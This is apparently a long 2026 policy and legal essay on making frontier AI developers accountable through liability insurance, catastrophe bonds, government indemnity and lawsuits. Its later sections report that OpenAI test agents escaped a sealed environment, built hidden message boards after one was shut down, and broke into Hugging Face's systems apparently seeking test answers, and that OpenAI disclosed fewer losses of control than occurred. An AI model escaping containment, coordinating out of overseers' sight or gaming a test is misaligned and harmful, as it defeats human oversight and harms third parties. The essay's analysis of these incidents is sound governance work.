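*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom the policyholder has harmed. Insurers would then do the job that recent bills give to IVOs. An insurer that wrongly judges a developer safe has to pay for the resulting accident, while an outside evaluator who makes the same mistake may be embarrassed but usually doesn't have to pay. Gabriel Weil is a law professor and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which republished the essay after AI Frontiers published it in July.

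Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge any model. Developers would get no immunity from lawsuits. Weil thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already calls for licensed verifiers.

Developers would still pay their assessors, as Gujarat's factories did, but an insurer that assessed them too leniently would lose money. Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover and thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If it charges $10 million to win the client, it loses $10 million a year on average, even if no one checks its work.

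Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, as proof that private certification works. Weil argues that the example counts against them, because the laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests themselves, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. Many of the people an AI model might harm are not its customers, so they can't demand safety in the same way. Weil thinks car insurance, which nearly every US state requires, is a better example to follow. Car insurers pay for the harm that drivers cause, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

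### How an insurer polices a developer

An insurer has four main ways to influence a policyholder:

- It can charge more for risk. Weil expects insurers to look at a model's training compute, test results and deployment, and to add a surcharge where the evidence is unclear. A developer could then save money by showing them more.
- It can attach conditions. A policy might require tight security for model weights, or a fresh assessment before a much larger training run.
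- It can inspect. The insurer's money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep looking and to insist on repairs.
- It can refuse to insure the developer at all.

Refusal is the most powerful of these when a company can't operate without cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. In 2012, US and European sanctions cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Under Weil's plan, an insurer could stop a frontier developer in much the same way. Weil accepts this, and describes a developer having to slow down because it can't afford the premium as "the system working".

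Insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the policy's conditions. This would punish a careless developer but leave its victims with nothing, so laws on compulsory car insurance often make the insurer pay the victim anyway and recover the money from the driver. A similar rule for AI would give insurers more reason to inspect developers before an accident.

The standard objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes. Insurers limit it by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. Whether insurance makes a developer more careful overall depends on how careful the developer was before, and one facing a very large risk may not have been careful enough.

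### Harm that a developer can't pay for

Suppose a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. (The figures in this example are invented.) The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the developer has $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million, or 5% of the expected harm. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible catastrophe gets larger. According to Lawfare, competition also worsens the problem, because the first developer to release a very capable model may gain an enormous advantage.

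Now suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover on top of the developer's assets. The insurer's expected loss is $100 million a year, which it passes on in the premium. Together, the developer and the insurer bear $150 million of the expected harm, or 15%.

Compulsory insurance can make more precautions worth buying for a developer. Suppose a precaution halved the risk and so saved society an average of $500 million a year. Without insurance, it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer wouldn't pay $60 million for it. With insurance, the developer's premium would also fall by $50 million, bringing its total saving to $75 million, so it would buy the precaution. This works only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. Even then, the developer would reject the precaution if it cost $200 million, although society would gain more than twice that.

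The other 85% of the expected harm remains uncovered, and $100 billion of cover is far more than insurers now offer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

### Proposals for the rest

Weil concedes that insurance alone can't deal with extreme risks. In a large enough catastrophe, the insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay the full damages, and would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

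Weil also argues that mostly the same precautions, such as better security and containment, would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. This is probably true of hacking, but less so of other risks. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of cover expects to pay $100 million a year in copyright claims, and sees a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would use up the whole policy. The catastrophe adds only $1 million to its expected claims, so the insurer would do better to hire copyright lawyers than biosecurity experts.

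Weil also proposes that courts award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this may be unconstitutional, and that courts' guesses about the size of the risk would vary too much to guide developers.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors' money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts them from insurance against hurricanes and earthquakes:

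1. Investors buy a bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors interest every year. It pays more if an independent index rates its safety practices as poor.
3. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity releases the money for compensation and the investors lose it.
4. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

A bond's money is set aside from the start, so it can't go bankrupt as an insurer can. The contract has to define what counts as a catastrophe. A court judgment would be an accurate but slow trigger for payment. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the harm.

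The proposal estimates that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, that would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. In the example above, $500 million would raise the share of expected harm that someone bears from 5% to only 5.05%. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $5 billion, which would raise the share to 5.5%. The safety index might still be useful, because it would put a public price on each developer's practices. But if developers paid for the index, its publisher could face the same temptation as the credit rating agencies.

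Trout proposes that the government insure the risks that nobody else can. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated chance of a disaster. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, so the fee can reflect the full harm even if nobody could pay for it afterwards. In the invented example, a fee of $850 million a year would cover the missing 85%. Halving the risk would then save the developer $425 million in fees, so the $200 million precaution would be worth buying.

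The US government's indemnity program for nuclear power shows why the fee must depend on risk. It charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so an operator could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn more. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered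 developers.

However, the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, and experts can honestly make the same mistake. Charging a company hundreds of millions of dollars based on a survey would also be politically difficult.

| | Compulsory insurance | Catastrophe bond | Government indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | Government sets the amount of cover; the insurer sets conditions | The bond contract and the index's publisher | Government |
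| Who sees the evidence? | The insurer and experts it hires | The index's assessors | Developers and experts, who share only their estimates |
| Who decides that there was a breach? | The insurer; courts decide on liability | The index's assessors; the contract defines a catastrophe | Nobody; the survey sets a price |
| What follows from a breach? | A higher premium or loss of cover | Higher interest | A higher fee |
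| Who pays the enforcer? | The developer, through premiums | Probably developers | Developers, through fees |

### Do insurers reduce risk or only price it?

Insurers have sometimes substantially improved safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites workers' compensation. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed over those decades, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining.

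Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring catastrophic risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a US reactor operator must buy private liability insurance, now about $500 million for a large reactor. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the private liability insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), covers damage to the plants themselves. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten. But a strict federal regulator also keeps its own inspectors at every plant, so the industry's record is better evidence for adding insurance to regulation than for replacing regulation with insurance.

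Cyber insurance did worse. CSIS recounts that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and set shallow security requirements that they enforced inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Trout adds that insurers sometimes provided lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's payout but made another breach more likely.

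The business still did well, so an insurer can evidently make money from a risk without reducing it. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) puts the current value of the business in the United States at $16.6 billion.

Cyber insurers have recently improved by scanning clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and by agreeing to require certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

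Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to explain this mixed record. Insurance can reduce harm when policyholders would otherwise take too little care, for example because they are judgment-proof or overconfident. Frontier developers may well be both. But the insurer must also have the means and motive to make policyholders more careful. Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish companies for ordinary defects.

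### Insurers are leaving AI

Most large insurers are now trying to cover less AI risk. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI claims (Riedenstein 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

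John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Coverage is already uncertain. AIUC's July report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in "silent" cover, from policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers may not know they are covering these risks, in which case they have no reason to police them. For example, many cyber policies cover attacks by an unauthorized person, and it is unclear whether an AI agent acting on its own would count (Insurance Business, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*).

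Riedenstein hopes that exclusions will improve safety by making companies adopt better standards to regain coverage. This could work for a bank that uses a chatbot, but it does little about a developer's largest risks, because a developer without insurance is just as judgment-proof as before.

A few specialists offer AI cover. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Lloyd's syndicates back the policies Armilla sells, so the company that assesses a client isn't necessarily the one that loses most if the assessment is wrong. This partly removes the advantage of using insurers as enforcers.

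AIUC comes closest to Weil's model. It insures clients, such as the AI voice company ElevenLabs, only if their AI agents meet AIUC-1, its own safety and reliability standard, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. Its founders include Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly of METR (Fortune, 2025). But AIUC-1 is a standard for agents that businesses use, so a developer could meet it with a customer-service agent while training a much more dangerous model.

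Frontier developers have little insurance cover compared with their risks. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.3% of the $100 billion policy in the example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

No US law yet requires AI developers to buy more insurance. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), not insurance. California does require companies that test self-driving cars to have $5 million of insurance or a similar guarantee. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of its proposed liability directive and then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

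### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Weil's plan assumes that insurers can price AI risks without data on past losses. Insurers have done this before with satellites and nuclear reactors. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report's estimate was once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure proved roughly right. AI is easier to study than a reactor in one way, since testers can attack a live model cheaply and repeatedly.

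But AI models change faster than reactors did. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. A single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, and insurers know much less than their clients about how the clients use AI. The size of a typical claim is also hard to guess. False statements by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while a company is suing Google for $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search results. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* adds that it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

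Trout replies that even crude prices would help. If premiums depended only on a developer's size and how widely it deployed its models, they would still make rapid expansion more expensive. But they would slow careful and careless developers equally, and neither could lower its premiums by being safer.

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't give it good access. That would put it in a stronger position than METR has at Anthropic, where Anthropic can end the arrangement. But a developer could look for an insurer that demanded less access.

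### If courts don't make developers pay

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. If courts would hold the developer liable for only one in five harms, the insurer has a stake in only a fifth of the damage. The insurer could also halve its expected claims without preventing any accidents, by hiring better lawyers who reduce that proportion to one in ten.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others close to the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, but that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm by itself. Developers have also limited what most business customers can recover from them. For example, OpenAI's standard terms generally cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

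Many legal scholars think it will usually be impossible to prove that a developer was negligent, because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. They would make companies pay for the harm their AI causes whether or not they were careless. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that the usual case for this rule is biased in its favor. Trout supports such a rule for catastrophes, because insurers would then gain more from preventing harm than from disputing blame. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Without such a law, compulsory insurance might mostly pay legal fees.

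### Competition on laxity

Weil expects competition to make insurers price risk accurately, because one that charges too little will lose money. This is reasonable for common claims, but the losses from rare ones may come too late to matter. An insurer that ignores a 0.1% yearly risk has a 99% chance of going ten years without a loss from it. In the meantime, it can take clients from more careful insurers by charging less, and the managers who set its prices can collect their bonuses and leave.

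A large developer could also avoid outside scrutiny by setting up a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive isn't independent of the developer, and any money it loses is the developer's own. Trout therefore wants a narrow law that requires cover for catastrophes and bans pure captives. A broad requirement to carry some insurance would be easier to satisfy with a cheap policy and a checklist.

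Trout would also avoid competition between insurers by having one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that frontier developers form a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each member would have to help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to object if a rival took too many risks. A single insurer would also keep the full benefit of any research that reduced claims, whereas competing insurers could copy each other's research.

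But all the members would like low premiums, and they might agree to overlook a risk they were all taking. And if the law required cover and only the mutual sold it, five developers could shut down a sixth by refusing to insure it. Trout's fallback is for government to make insurance companies offer the cover through a joint pool, like the one for nuclear liability. The developers wouldn't own the pool, but Trout expects it to charge higher premiums and have a more hostile relationship with them.

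## A private lawsuit: the case over the Hugging Face breach

Liability insurance gives insurers a reason to police developers only if someone is likely to sue. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small nonprofit, sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. LASST, which wasn't hacked itself, wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone else, and isn't seeking damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case of its kind against an AI developer.

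### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in a sealed environment without internet access, and OpenAI had left off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the complaint's timeline, much of which comes from OpenAI's own report on the incident:

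- By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet.
- On June 26, they took control of an internal software tool, which they had been using to leave each other messages.
- On July 5, OpenAI took the tool offline. It resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built a new message board.
- On July 10 and 11, agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

About 700 agents took part in the breach. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to their test and says they reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

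Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report whose opening Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

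The emails were about monitoring in general, and executives at a large company receive many warnings about problems that never occur. OpenAI's conduct in early July is harder to excuse. It had found a compromised tool in its own test environment, and it restarted the tests after two days. The people who decided when to restart worked for a company that wanted the results quickly, and nobody outside the company knew they were making that decision.

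### What LASST claims

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Under the "unlawful" category, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. LASST relies on the state's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took data, and introduced harmful code.

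Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't argue that the agents acted by themselves. It can still use other defenses, for example that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The claim may depend on the word "knowingly". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that one of LASST's two arguments on this point is that the agents themselves acted knowingly. METR's inquiry did find agents whose written reasoning described their conduct as out of bounds. But courts normally attribute to a company what its human staff know, and it is an open question whether a company also knows what its software has worked out.

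LASST also says that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Even serious carelessness would not meet either standard. The best evidence for this claim is probably the ignored emails and the restart on July 7. They suggest that OpenAI knew its tests were badly contained, but not necessarily that anyone there expected the agents to attack another company.

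The unfairness claim doesn't depend on a crime. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense a priority. The claim avoids the argument about knowledge, but California's courts have never settled on a single test for unfairness.

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It also asks for a ban on unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, and for its lawyers' fees. Such an order would add to existing law, because a company that disobeys a court order is in contempt and can be punished without a new lawsuit. But the proposed order also contains the word "knowingly", so after another breach OpenAI could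 again say that it didn't know. An order forbidding OpenAI to restart a test after an escape until an outside expert had checked the environment would be much easier to enforce, though a judge would have to be willing to write it.

OpenAI has called the breach "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

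LASST is suing for itself, not bringing a class action, in which one plaintiff sues for everybody with the same injury. It can still ask for an order that protects the public, because California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff with standing of its own can do this alone. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a separate case, a proposed class action against OpenAI from October 13.

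### Who may sue, and over what loss

Standing is the requirement that a person who sues has the kind of stake in the matter that the law recognizes. It is probably the weakest part of LASST's case, which has to go through these steps:

1. Under the hacking statute itself, only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue, and only after suffering damage or loss. Hugging Face could do so. LASST can't.
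2. Under the Unfair Competition Law, anyone can sue who has lost money or property as a result of the unlawful or unfair practice. The plaintiff need not be the person who was hacked.
3. An organization's staff time can count as lost money. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that this could be enough, provided that the work served a mission the association already had and was not preparation for the lawsuit.
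4. LASST says that the breach took up dozens of hours of its staff's time. They put other projects aside to explain it to the public, regulators and civil society groups, and have given three briefings.

OpenAI can reply that a group like LASST explains AI incidents to regulators anyway, so the breach did not harm it. OpenAI can also argue that some of those hours went into preparing to sue. The doctors' association was in a stronger position because it was helping members whom the insurer's policy directly affected.

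Suing in state court helps LASST. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't get standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. California's courts don't have to follow that rule.

California requires private plaintiffs to have lost something because the earlier rule was abused. Before 2004, anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. A Beverly Hills firm called the Trevor Law Group sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over trivial violations, then offered to drop the cases for a few thousand dollars each. The judge in the law merchant model faced the same temptation to use enforcement power to extract payments. In 2004, voters approved a ballot measure limiting private suits to people who had lost something.

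Hugging Face would have no trouble with standing, and could ask for damages as well. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. One may be that Hugging Face hosts models from many AI developers, including OpenAI, and would rather not sue the companies it works with. The damage also seems to have been modest, so a lawsuit could cost more than it recovered. Not suing is sensible for the company, but it is considering only its own loss. The main reason to prevent another breach is the harm it could do to other people, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers went down.

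### Why the case doesn't rest on SB 53

California already has a frontier AI safety statute, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that violates these rules or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The statute lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but it doesn't give the general public a private right of action, meaning a right to sue over violations.

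LASST could have tried to enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, as it did with the hacking statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. SB 53 reserves only the fines for the attorney general, and LASST is asking for a court order rather than a fine. OpenAI would have argued that the legislature plainly meant to bar private enforcement. A court might have agreed, and LASST would then have lost months on a preliminary point.

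The facts also fit the hacking statute better than they fit SB 53, which concerns catastrophes on the same scale as those in Illinois's law. The Hugging Face breach was far smaller, so the parties would have argued about whether poor control of the tests also amounted to poor management of catastrophic risk.

When only one official can enforce a law, that official can leave a complaint unaddressed without explaining why. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high. The group said that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, and that these were missing. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for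 long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and without a lawsuit, OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework stood.

### What the attorney general did

States responded more strongly to the breach. Fifteen of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena the day after LASST sued, and filed his own case on November 16.

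The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested its models under strict control when it was not following its own internal policies. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It doesn't cite SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can include violations of other statutes.

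Bonta has several advantages over LASST. He doesn't have to show that the state lost any money. He could also demand documents before suing. That led OpenAI to tell investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. But according to the complaint, OpenAI otherwise supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even a state with subpoena powers can have trouble getting a developer's records, at least until a judge orders the company to produce them.

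OpenAI's spokesperson said that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the breach, and to its new safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and a developer that expects a lawsuit after publishing a frank report may publish less next time. However, OpenAI had not volunteered the figure of 80.

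The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its parent foundation, plus any profits from the violations. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, they could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately. That is far more than the state would likely collect under SB 53.

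| | LASST's suit | The attorney general's suit | A suit under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | Legislators wrote the hacking law; a judge would write the order | Legislators wrote the laws; a judge would write the order | Legislators list the topics; the developer writes its framework |
| Who sees the evidence? | LASST's lawyers, once the court process gives them access | The attorney general, by subpoena | The attorney general |
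| Who decides that there was a breach? | A court | A court | A court |
| What follows from a breach? | An order, then punishment for contempt | Orders, penalties, loss of profits | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who pays the enforcer? | LASST's funders, or OpenAI if it loses | The public | The public |

### How a voluntary standard can bind a company that never signed it

Neither lawsuit depends on negligence, the usual claim for injuries caused by carelessness. But many lawyers expect negligence law to give voluntary safety standards some force, even where no statute does. A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury, but need not show that anyone made a promise.

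Courts need some way to decide what reasonable care is. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose constant human monitoring of a test would cost $2 million and prevent a 5% chance of $100 million in harm (invented figures). The expected harm is $5 million, so a developer that skipped the monitoring would be negligent. In practice a jury has no reliable figure for the probability, so it is more likely to look at what other companies do and what the defendant's own rules required.

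Suppose that three developers publish a rule against restarting a test after an escape until someone has found the cause. A fourth developer doesn't join them. It restarts a test the day after an escape, and its agents shut down a hospital's computers. An injured patient's lawyer can show the jury the other companies' rule as evidence that the precaution was known and practical. The lawyer's case is stronger if the fourth developer had its own such rule and ignored it. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that an employer's own safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires.

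An industry can't protect itself by having no standards, either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

SB 53 might also support a private negligence claim. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A person hurt in a catastrophe could therefore argue that the developer was negligent because it broke its published framework, without suing under SB 53 itself. No court has tested this argument, and a liability shield could block the claim.

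The argument has some large gaps. Like Illinois's law, using companies' own policies as evidence against them gives them a reason to keep those policies vague. The plaintiff also has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. And California generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighborhood. Many victims of a large cyberattack could be in the same position, with lost income but no physical injury or property damage.

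### How much private suits can do

The main attraction of a private suit is that nobody has to approve it. A private plaintiff can act even if officials are friendly with a developer or busy with something else. LASST filed seven weeks before the state did. Unlike an embedded evaluator, it didn't need OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI can't end the case by withdrawing an invitation, as it could an evaluator's access.

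Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can also demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. LASST could ask for the emails the two employees sent and the records of the decision to restart the tests. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, but the judge would decide, and California's rules presume that documents filed with a court are public. METR had no judge to appeal to when Anthropic redacted its report. However, much of what the parties exchange is never filed, and a settlement could keep it private permanently.

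The obvious drawback is delay. LASST could not have sued in May, when agents first reached the internet, because nobody outside OpenAI knew they had. A court order could still prevent a second breach, but only if it came soon enough. The doctors' association that sued Aetna in 2012 did not establish until 2023 that its staff time could give it standing. Even if LASST's case took a quarter as long, OpenAI would have replaced the models involved several times before the court considered whether the company had broken the law.

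A weak case could also leave later plaintiffs worse off. If an appeals court decided that a developer doesn't "knowingly" do what its agents do, the hacking statute would be of little use against autonomous AI until the legislature changed it. Hugging Face had a direct loss and better evidence, so it would have been a safer plaintiff to bring the first case on this question.

Another question is what judges are competent to order. On November 12, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law, and Whitmer is one of their lawyers. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In their complaint, they call it unlawful to develop superintelligence or to let AI systems improve themselves. A judge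 who agreed would have to decide where ordinary progress stops and superintelligence begins, and which uses of AI in research count as self-improvement. All five companies would dispute the answer.

LASST's request is much narrower, and a judge who granted it would not have to design the safeguards alone. Courts can appoint experts, and settlements often require a company to pay for an outside monitor who reports to the judge. A monitor at OpenAI would do much the same work as an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI would need the court's permission to remove the monitor.

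## OpenAI's charitable mission: attorneys general and private plaintiffs

LASST is suing under a hacking law that applies to everyone. OpenAI also has a duty that its main competitors don't, because it started in 2015 as a charity and a charity still controls it. The charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from lawyers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, stresses that building AGI is not itself the mission.

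This purpose works like an agreement with the public. Donors gave OpenAI money, and the government exempted it from tax, on the understanding that it would use its assets for everyone's benefit. But the public as a whole can't sue to enforce that understanding.

### Who can sue for all of humanity

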